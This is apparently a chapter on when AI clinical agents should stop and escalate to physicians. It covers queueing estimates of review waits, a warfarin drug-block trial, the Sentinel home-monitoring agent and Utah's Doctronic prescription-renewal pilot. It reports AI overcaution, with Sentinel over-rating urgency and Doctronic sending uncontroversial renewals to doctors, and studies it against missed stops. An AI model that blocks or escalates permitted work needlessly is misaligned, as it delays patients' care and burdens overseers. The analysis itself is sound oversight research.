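The patient has to wait for the review, however good the reviewer is. Stopping the workflow prevents some wrong actions but also delays some correct ones, and whether this helps the patient overall depends largely on how fast their condition worsens.

In the cost rule, the harm of waiting, D, is the harm per hour multiplied by the length of the wait. If a review prevents 14 points of expected harm and uses 2 points of the physician's time, it is worthwhile as long as the wait does less than 12 points of harm. If waiting harms the patient by 1 point an hour, the wait must be shorter than 12 hours. At 12 points an hour it must be shorter than one hour, and at 60 points an hour, shorter than 12 minutes.

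Harm from delay also rarely builds up at a steady rate. A stroke patient loses brain tissue from the first minute, but a patient waiting for a repeat prescription may not be harmed until the tablets run out.

### A trial that blocked the same two drugs

Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues ran a randomised trial of a computer block on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination that endangers the 71-year-old. They ran it at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published it in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. The hospitals' pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing it.

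The trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, either to the usual phone call or to a block in the ordering software. Penn Medicine calls the block a "nearly hard stop". A soft stop only warns the clinician, a hard stop blocks the order, and a nearly hard stop blocks it unless the clinician justifies it by a deliberately inconvenient route. Clinicians saw a message that the combination was prohibited except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

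The block changed prescribing substantially. It fired 194 times for 52 patients, and clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of those alerts. In the comparison group, where the software silently recorded 148 orders that would have set off the alert, clinicians didn't reorder after 13.5%. Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder after statistical adjustment, but that figure describes odds. In plain counts, they reordered about half as often (43% against 86.5%). The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

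Each month, the investigators also looked for patients whom the block had harmed or might have harmed. They found four:

- One patient waited three days for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.
- A critically ill patient didn't receive the same drug as protection against infection.
- One patient went without warfarin for a day.
- Another went without warfarin for three days.

The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six of the planned seven months. The board had at first questioned the trial's ethics because its members were so sure the block would work that they didn't want to withhold it from the comparison group.

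The four delayed patients were about one in 13 of those whose orders set off the block, which is a lot for a safety measure. But the trial doesn't show that the block did more harm than good, because it counted the patients who were delayed but not the patients who benefited, only the orders that were dropped. Of the 194 alerts, 111 ended without a reorder, compared with about 26 expected at the comparison group's rate, so the block probably accounts for the other 85. Nobody checked how many of those 85 orders would have led to bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

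The main outcome also didn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A clinician who gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed counted as a success, as did one who reordered it after 11 minutes. A hospital that judges its agents by how many risky orders they stop would make the same mistake.

### What carries over to AI agents

A patient who really needs a drug should be able to get it more easily after a block on an agent's order than after the Pennsylvania block, because a clinician takes over and can still prescribe by hand. In the Pennsylvania trial, the software overruled clinicians who were already looking after the patient and might have had a good reason for the order.

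Agents are more dangerous in another respect, because nobody may be watching the screen when an agent's order freezes. The clinicians in the trial saw at once that the computer had refused their order, and staff saw their hospital patients every day. The 71-year-old is at home, and a three-day delay like the ones in the trial could easily happen to her if nobody was responsible for the order and it had no deadline.

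A rule that holds every new trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole order for patients on warfarin would be nearly the same as the block used in the trial. According to Brian Strom, this interaction is one of the few that have been shown to matter. Yet after the trial, about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Even a well-chosen fixed rule will stop some appropriate orders, so it needs a quick override for patients who need the drug.

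The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to agent systems. The trial, run in 2006 and 2007, compared a single rule for a single pair of drugs with a phone call from a pharmacist. An agent system might have hundreds of triggers, all sending cases to the same few physicians.

### How fast a queue grows

When several frozen orders reach one physician, the wait depends on how busy the physician is. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the mean wait before a review begins:

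mean wait = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

Here λ is the number of escalations an hour and μ is the number of cases the physician can clear in an hour. If a review takes five minutes on average, μ is 12. With ten escalations an hour, the mean wait is 10/(12 × 2) = 0.42 hours, or 25 minutes.

The chance of waiting longer than t hours is (λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t). The table uses both formulas.

| Escalations an hour | Share of the physician's time in use | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over an hour |
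|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 11% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 34% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Going from 10 escalations an hour to 11 adds five minutes of work but lengthens everyone's wait by 30 minutes. The patients who arrive in an hour wait a total of 250 minutes at the lower rate (10 patients × 25 minutes) and 605 at the higher one (11 × 55). So the extra case adds almost six hours of waiting, most of it for other patients. A threshold set by counting only the escalated patient's delay will therefore send too many cases to a busy physician.

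Green notes in *Queueing Analysis in Healthcare* that a physician's spare time keeps the wait short, although managers often treat high utilisation as a sign of productivity. If a physician can clear five cases an hour alongside other work, sending an average of five an hour would make the queue grow all day. Even at four an hour, the mean wait would be 48 minutes.

This is the M/M/1 model. The two Ms stand for random arrivals and random review times, and the 1 for one physician. The model assumes that cases arrive one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short and a few are very long. The physician takes cases in the order they arrive, and no case leaves the queue before review. Green reports that the assumption of random arrivals is a good fit for unscheduled patients in emergency departments and intensive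 care units.

Agents may fit the model less well. A broken database connection could freeze 40 orders in the same minute, and laboratory results often arrive in batches. Both would make waits longer than those in the table. But the formula gives a long-run average, and when the physician is nearly fully occupied, a queue that starts the shift empty takes many hours to reach it. For one short shift, 55 minutes is therefore too high an estimate. It becomes more realistic if each shift hands its backlog to the next.

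The wait also depends on how much review times vary. An approximation in teaching notes by Graves (2005) implies that if every review took exactly five minutes, the wait at ten escalations an hour would fall from 25 minutes to about 12. If a few very long cases made review times vary more than the model assumes, the wait could double. A hospital could shorten the wait by passing long cases, such as those that need a call to the family, to somebody outside the main queue.

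### Who waits when urgent cases go first

A hospital can also let urgent cases jump the queue. Suppose two of the ten escalations an hour are urgent and eight are routine. The physician finishes the case in hand before taking an urgent one. Because the physician is busy 83% of the time, and a review in progress has five minutes left on average, a new case first waits about 4.2 minutes for that review to end. Adding the other cases that go ahead gives:

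urgent wait = 4.2 / (1 − 2/12) = 5 minutes

routine wait = 5 / (1 − 10/12) = 30 minutes

The average wait over all ten cases is still 25 minutes, since putting urgent cases first doesn't give the physician any more time. If the physician interrupts routine reviews as soon as an urgent case arrives, the wait for urgent cases falls to one minute, but the physician loses concentration on the other patient.

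Putting urgent cases first helps less when agents call too many cases urgent. With eight urgent cases and two routine ones, the urgent cases wait 12.5 minutes and the routine ones 75. A trigger that overrates urgency delays both the patients it correctly identifies as urgent and those it leaves at the back of the queue.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration studied this trade-off for software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, found that such software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, because in quiet ones few scans are waiting.

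Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, then examined the effect on other patients by simulating one radiologist reading brain scans that took half an hour each on average. When software flagged only strokes caused by a blocked large artery, those patients' scans moved up and scans showing bleeding under the skull waited longer. Time savings for the stroke patients peaked at a setting with about 20% false alarms, where patients with bleeding waited less than 15 minutes longer. As false alarms rose further, the savings shrank and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

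A second tool for that kind of bleeding solved the problem for those patients. But no software checked for another type of bleed, around the brain's surface, and patients who had it waited considerably longer than they would have without any AI. The researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than the bleeding the software flagged.

These results come from simulations, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data to confirm them for several tools at once. The effect is hard to avoid, though, because it follows from the order of the queue. In a prescribing system, a patient whose danger matches a named trigger goes first, and a patient with an equally serious danger that no rule covers goes to the back. A nurse or pharmacist should be able to move a case up by hand.

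### Alert overload

Hospital software has long interrupted clinicians too often. Clinicians override most drug interaction warnings, dismissing them and going ahead. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates between 49% and 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives rates above 90% for some medication alerts and describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true warnings.

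*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* says that a clinician may override a warning because it is a duplicate, because the patient is a known exception or because the decision was justified. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, and the paper recommends tracking response times, reasons for overrides and later harm alongside the rate. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose.

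More alerts seem to make each one less effective, but the evidence is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' ratings of their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may simply have had sicker patients or busier wards.

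A freeze causes a much longer delay than a pop-up warning, which takes seconds to dismiss. Clinicians at one academic hospital described in the review of shared decision support received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant in hindsight. If each alert had been a freeze with a five-minute review, the reviews would have taken a physician four hours per admission. The hospital withdrew the system, and a more selective version produced 75% fewer alerts.

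*Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* reports that deciding which alerts to remove is difficult because physicians disagree about which ones are safe to remove. The same review cites a machine-learning model that predicted, with 91% to 96% accuracy, which alerts clinicians would override. But if clinicians override 90% of alerts, a model that always predicted an override would also be right 90% of the time. And if they override the warfarin warning out of habit, a model trained on their behaviour would learn to suppress it.

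A long queue also tempts physicians to hurry. At ten escalations an hour, a physician who cuts each review from five minutes to four reduces the mean wait from 25 minutes to eight. The extra errors from quicker reviews are much harder to see than the shorter queue, so the hospital should look at waiting times and planted-error results together.

Health systems are already worried about capacity. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says that people are bad at monitoring algorithms and that "there are not enough humans" to do it. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care wants hospitals to calculate how much extra demand a tool will create before they launch it. For escalations, a hospital can do most of that calculation with the queue formula and the number of escalations counted in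 a silent trial.

### How many of an agent's alarms are false?

That calculation also needs an estimate of how many stops are false, and a 2026 study of home monitoring shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested Sentinel, an agent that reviews blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. This is a different group from the one behind *Tiered Agentic Oversight*. Sentinel ran on Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, and used 21 tools to look up the patient's history. It gave each reading one of four levels, each with its own time limit:

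- Emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- Urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours.
- Monitor: review the reading within 14 days.
- Not an issue: do nothing.

The researchers used 500 past readings from 340 patients, and no result affected anyone's care. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated the readings, with three of the six rating each one. All three chose different levels for 33 readings, which left 467 with a majority rating.

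Sentinel matched the majority on 69.4% of the readings. It rated 105 (22.5%) as more urgent than the majority did and 38 (8.1%) as less urgent. It correctly classified 23 of the 24 emergencies but only 45 of the 80 urgent readings. The majority agreed with 23 of its 56 emergency classifications.

The clinicians' ratings are an uncertain standard for comparison, because any two clinicians agreed on only 59.7% of readings. They worked from prepared summaries and typically took between 7 and 28 seconds per reading. So Kim and colleagues asked two other physicians to review the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority.

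| Second physician's view | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As urgent as Sentinel said, or more | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| More urgent than the majority said, less than Sentinel said | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| The majority was right | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues add the top two rows together to conclude that the physicians upheld the agent in 88% to 94% of these cases. The physicians fully agreed with Sentinel's level, or chose a higher one, in 41% and 65% of cases.

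Some of the alarms were clearly valuable. In one case, the majority saw no problem with a weight of 72 kg. Sentinel found that the patient, an 87-year-old woman with swollen legs, had left hospital the day before and gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which suggested fluid retention. One physician agreed that she needed contact within a day, and the other called it an emergency.

The check was also biased in the agent's favour. Both physicians could see Sentinel's reasoning and the original ratings, and physicians often follow an AI's reasoning even when it is wrong. Nobody re-examined the 38 readings Sentinel rated too low, so the check could only improve its results. No person re-examined the 88 readings it rated one level too high. Two language models sorted all 105 by type, and one of them was the model Sentinel runs on. The company that makes Sentinel paid for the study, and the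 six clinicians who supplied the original ratings co-wrote it.

The number of false stops among those 17 alarms depends on the definition: all 17 going by the majority, ten or six if the level has to be right, two or one if some increase in urgency was right, and none after discussion. A hospital that reports a rate of false stops has to say which definition it used, and keep the agent's reasoning and any earlier ratings from the physicians who judge the cases.

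Needless calls should also be counted separately from calls that came too soon. Many of the 105 readings wouldn't have led to a needless call, because Sentinel only raised them from "not an issue" to "monitor" or from "urgent" to "emergency". If a call means contact within a day, Sentinel made 144 calls, of which 52 (36%) were needless in the majority's view. Rating an urgent case as an emergency doesn't waste a review, but it moves that patient ahead of others.

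Fixed limits applied to the same readings produced 148 needless calls and missed two patients who needed contact within a day. Sentinel made 96 fewer needless calls but missed 12 such patients, ten more than the fixed limits did. Whether this is an improvement depends on how sick those ten were.

Even with fewer false alarms, the workload would be heavy. Sentinel rated a third of all 500 readings as urgent or emergency. At 1,000 readings a day, the volume Kim and colleagues use to estimate costs, that would mean 332 calls a day, or about 14 an hour around the clock. One physician clearing 12 an hour would never catch up. One physician could handle the emergencies alone, about five an hour, with a mean wait of around four minutes, but someone else would have to handle the urgent readings.

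Older trials also suggest that the benefit of monitoring depends on having people who can respond. Kim and colleagues describe Tele-HF, a heart failure trial of daily telephone monitoring. It had no set procedure for responding to alerts, and the monitoring brought no significant improvement. In TIM-HF2, which had physicians on duty day and night, deaths fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%). The trials differed in other ways, including which patients took part, so staffing may explain only some of the difference in results.

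### Four ways to limit the harm of waiting

A time limit triggers a fallback when the physician hasn't responded, but it doesn't make the physician faster. At ten escalations an hour, about 31% of cases would wait more than 30 minutes if nobody stepped in. A 30-minute limit would therefore send up to three cases an hour to a second clinician, who would need time set aside for them. Those patients would already have waited half an hour by then.

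Letting two physicians share the queue from the beginning works much better. With ten escalations an hour, the mean wait falls from 25 minutes to about one. If an extra physician is too expensive, two departments can pool their queues. When two physicians each receive ten cases an hour separately, the mean wait is 25 minutes, but if they share all 20, it is about 11 minutes. Pooling works only if both physicians are competent to judge cases from both departments.

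A safe interim action makes each hour of waiting less harmful without shortening the wait. Suppose waiting for review causes a patient 60 points of harm an hour. A 25-minute wait then causes 25 points of harm, more than the 14 that the review prevents. If an interim treatment reduces the harm to 12 points an hour, the same wait causes only 5 points, as much as a five-minute wait without the treatment.

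A narrower freeze has a similar effect, because the rest of the patient's care continues. It can also shorten the queue if the hospital no longer freezes actions that are easy to reverse. Removing two of the ten escalations an hour cuts the mean wait from 25 minutes to ten. This is the easiest way to reduce delay if those two cases are false stops, but it is the most dangerous way if a physician needed to review them.

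### Sepsis, stroke and a routine refill

Suppose the 71-year-old reaches the emergency department that night, confused and with low blood pressure. Her infection may have turned into sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors generally try to start antibiotics within an hour when a patient may be in septic shock. A 60-minute limit like the one for Sentinel's emergencies would use up that whole hour before anyone had to act. The system should page several clinicians at once and give them only minutes to respond.

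The freeze should cover only the trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Blood cultures, fluids and the call to the emergency team should go ahead. If her allergies allow it, a good interim action is a first dose of a different antibiotic that physicians have approved in advance for patients on warfarin. An hour without any antibiotic is probably more dangerous for her than one dose of a drug that isn't ideal.

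A stroke is harder because there may be no safe interim drug. In a hypothetical case, another patient on warfarin suddenly can't move one arm. An agent proposes a clot-dissolving drug, and the medication agent objects. If the cause is a clot, the drug may save part of the brain, but usually only if given within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and sooner is better. The drug could kill the patient if the cause is a bleed or if warfarin has thinned the blood too much, and nobody can remove the drug once it is in the blood.

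That drug should stay frozen until a physician has seen the brain scan and the INR, even though every minute of delay matters. To shorten the wait, the scan, the blood test and the call to the stroke team should all start as soon as the freeze begins, and the physician should interrupt routine reviews to take the case. If the scan takes 20 minutes, a physician who responds within five adds no delay.

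How long a routine refill can wait depends on how many tablets the patient has left. If a patient has five days' worth left and the pharmacy needs one day, the physician can decide at any time in the next four days, and no one needs to be paged at night. But if urgent cases always go first, some refills may never be reviewed. Suppose two urgent cases and 11 refills arrive every hour, and the physician can clear 12 cases. The urgent cases still wait only about six minutes, so the service seems to be working, but the backlog of refills grows by one every hour. The system should therefore move each refill up the queue as the patient's supply runs down.

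Physicians can also approve a few days' supply in the meantime. For warfarin, this is safe only if a recent INR was in the target range, because more tablets would harm someone whose blood is already too thin. But delaying a warfarin refill can also cause harm. Two of the four delays that ended the Pennsylvania trial involved warfarin, and the shorter of the two lasted one day.

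## What happened when such systems were used with patients?

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot of AI prescribing that let a system from the company Doctronic handle part of the work of renewing real patients' routine prescriptions. The pilot's early results include how often the system escalated to a physician and how often physicians thought it should have.

### What the Utah system may renew

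Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules while a company tests a product. It set Doctronic's terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It also asks patients whether the drug is working and whether they have had side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses or follow-up tests. If it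 finds no problem, it recommends the renewal.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. In a policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Neither of the 71-year-old's drugs should qualify, because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would be a new short course and warfarin needs regular INR tests. But Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk situations.

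The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although in the same memo the Office describes kidney tests as relevant to it. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, newer blood thinners that don't need INR tests but can still cause serious bleeding.

### When the system has to call a physician

Under the agreement, the system must escalate a request to a physician in any of these situations:

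- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The system detects conflicting information.
- The case falls outside clinical guidelines or is too complex.
- The patient may have a complication related to the drug.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and may escalate any renewal to a Doctronic physician. This gives someone outside Doctronic a chance to catch a mistake, although the physician who then decides works with the company.

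The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without giving their values, and it promises immediate attention for urgent cases without setting a deadline. If the system can't read the label or match the patient's name, it tells the patient that it can't help and provides an email address for technical support, without calling a physician. This may prevent fraud, but a patient who is almost out of medication still needs someone to renew the prescription.

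Doctronic describes its system as "multi-agent" in the agreement but doesn't explain what each agent does or what happens when they disagree. The pilot can therefore show whether a multi-agent system calls a physician at the right times, but not whether disagreement among agents is a good reason to call one.

### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal in phases one and two, though in phase two only after it has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review a sample.

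| Phase | Patients covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe these phases differently. According to Fortune, phase one covers the first 250 renewals in each medication category. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. The signed agreement is more reliable, unless the state has since changed it.

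The move to phase two matters most because physicians will no longer be able to stop a renewal before it leaves the system. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes of the patient starting the conversation. If a physician reviews the case that evening, the patient may already have collected the drug.

In phase three, physicians would never see most of the errors. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous. A 5% sample would include at least one about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²), and a 10% sample 19% of the time.

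In October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The founders had thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Either far fewer people have used it, or the state wants more evidence than the first 250 patients provided.

### The first results

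In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

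The table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests. It counts a request as needing a physician if the reviewer wanted more information or agreed with the escalation.

| System's decision | Didn't need a physician | Needed a physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 87 unnecessary escalations are false stops, about 9% of all requests. The 65 renewals that physicians questioned would be missed stops, about 6% of all requests. The system stopped 193 of the 258 requests that needed a physician, or 75%.

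None of those 65 renewals reached a pharmacy without a physician's approval, because the pilot was in phase one. If the system doesn't improve by phase two and each of the 1,000 patients in that phase makes one request, about 65 could have a renewal waiting at the pharmacy before a physician asks for more information.

A 91% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because most renewals are appropriate. A system that renewed every prescription without asking any questions would have matched the physicians' judgement in 74% of cases. Doctronic's system matched it in 85% of cases, counting both renewals and escalations.

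### Is the agreement rate 91% or 97%?

Some accounts of the pilot use a different measure, the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate, which was 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. By this measure, the system missed 22 necessary stops instead of 65, and the share of necessary stops it made rises from 75% to 90%.

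The 91% figure is the better test of the system. The second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could reduce the number of missed stops but not find new ones. If they had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been another 33 possible missed stops. The test of Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, had a similar problem because only the readings that the agent might have rated too high were re-examined.

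The second reviews do show how much physicians differ. The second physician approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is fair only if pairs of physicians also reviewed ordinary renewals, on which they would agree more easily.

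### How much can these results show?

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the true agreement rate on recommended renewals could be from about 86% to 94%, and the share of necessary stops that the system made could be between 63% and 84%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, which is a conflict of interest. They also judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner didn't mention a stomach ulcer and the system didn't ask, both the system and the physician could approve the renewal, and this would count as agreement in the results. The physicians may also have trusted the system's recommendation too readily, as others did in the automation bias trials.

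On the other hand, some of the 65 missed stops may have been harmless. A physician who wants a laboratory result before renewing a drug hasn't found the drug dangerous, and the result might have been normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the medical risk of the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The company made these ratings itself, so they need an independent check too.

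The Office also said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but physicians may have prevented any harm the AI alone would have caused. Even without physicians, 250 patients would be too few to rule out rare harms, since a system that seriously harmed 1% of patients would have about an 8% chance of seriously harming none of the 250 (0.99²⁵⁰). The Office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

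### Should the system call physicians less often?

Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the Office welcomed the caution in a new system and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

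Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations, a high share for a safety check. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical orders, the best policy when reviews were quick was to escalate 200 orders, even though only 18% of those were wrong. Renewing a mild allergy drug unnecessarily does less harm than those wrong orders would, so fewer reviews may be right for such drugs. For a blood thinner, a system that misses a quarter of the cases needing a physician probably escalates too few.

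The workload wouldn't be a strong reason to loosen the system either. At 30,000 requests a year, it would escalate 8,400, or about 23 a day, which would take roughly two hours to review at five minutes each. A better way to reduce false stops would be to find out which questions cause them. If many escalations happen because a laboratory result is missing, the system could request the result a month before the tablets run out.

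### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared or another drug may now interact with the medication. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

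The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They said the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to help review the data. Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had set up a joint working group.

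The state's answer is a good defence of phase one, in which a physician must approve every renewal before the patient receives it. Suspending the pilot would therefore have prevented little harm. But the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when the drug may reach the patient before a physician sees the request, if one sees it at all. The state replied that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety first, but it didn't say how often the system could fail to stop when it should.

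The evidence from before the launch was also weak. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI and clinicians agreed on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and diagnosing a new complaint differs from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

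Stanford Law School's summary describes another drawback that the agreement rate can't measure. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they may find an unrelated problem. A renewal could be correct and still remove the patient's only reason to see a doctor that year. However, the Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and patients in this group may run out of their medication without an AI renewal.

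### Blood thinners and the missing medical record

Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding. He often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. Surescripts may show that a patient has been collecting a drug regularly, but it doesn't reliably include lab results, new diagnoses or hospital notes.

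In its May memo, the Office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record or, failing that, a video visit with a clinician. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and ask those who decline why. It argued in part that other services already renew drugs with limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give a patient an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's approval.

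The Office itself acknowledged a weakness in that comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and long-term treatment is where past records matter most. Two of its other reasons are weaker still. It relied partly on physicians reviewing every renewal, but they will stop doing so before the drug is sent once phase two begins. It also said that the list already excluded the drugs most sensitive to recent changes, yet in the same memo it proposed new safeguards for several drugs still on the list:

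- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which all increase bleeding: the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days, followed by a review twice a year.
- **Steroids such as prednisone**: the system could never renew a short course on its own. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
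- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts: patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and by July the state had done so.

These are fixed rules for specific dangers, but the bleeding questions depend on what patients notice and report. A slowly bleeding ulcer may cause no symptoms the patient recognises, so the requirement for recent blood tests is probably the stronger protection. The system could also check that requirement without relying on a language model.

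### More pilots in Utah

In October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state added a list sorted by risk, better links to medical records and third-party evaluation, which address some criticisms of Doctronic.

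Nolla Health's system goes further and can propose a first prescription. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces, and the system may suggest certain creams or other skin treatments. The third company, Expect Fitness, will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes phased oversight for all three. Licensed prescribers will at first review August AI's refills before patients receive them, and in a later phase will review them after patients receive them.

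These pilots are too new to add evidence about when a system should stop. They could add some if the companies publish the same four counts for each type of drug: justified escalations, unjustified escalations, accepted renewals and questioned renewals. Separate counts would help because an average over all 148 drugs could hide poor results with heart drugs if the system is excellent with allergy tablets.

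### A red warning in Kenyan clinics

A study in Kenya tested a warning that interrupts a clinician instead of stopping an AI agent. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. A single language model, GPT-4o, checked the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. The tool showed green if the model found no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a more serious concern the clinician had to look at before going on. The clinician still made the final decision.

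*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions are relative, so if clinicians without the tool made treatment errors in 30 of every 100 visits, those with it would make them in about 26.

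This is better evidence of a benefit than Utah has produced so far, because it includes a comparison group. But fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and the patients' own reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

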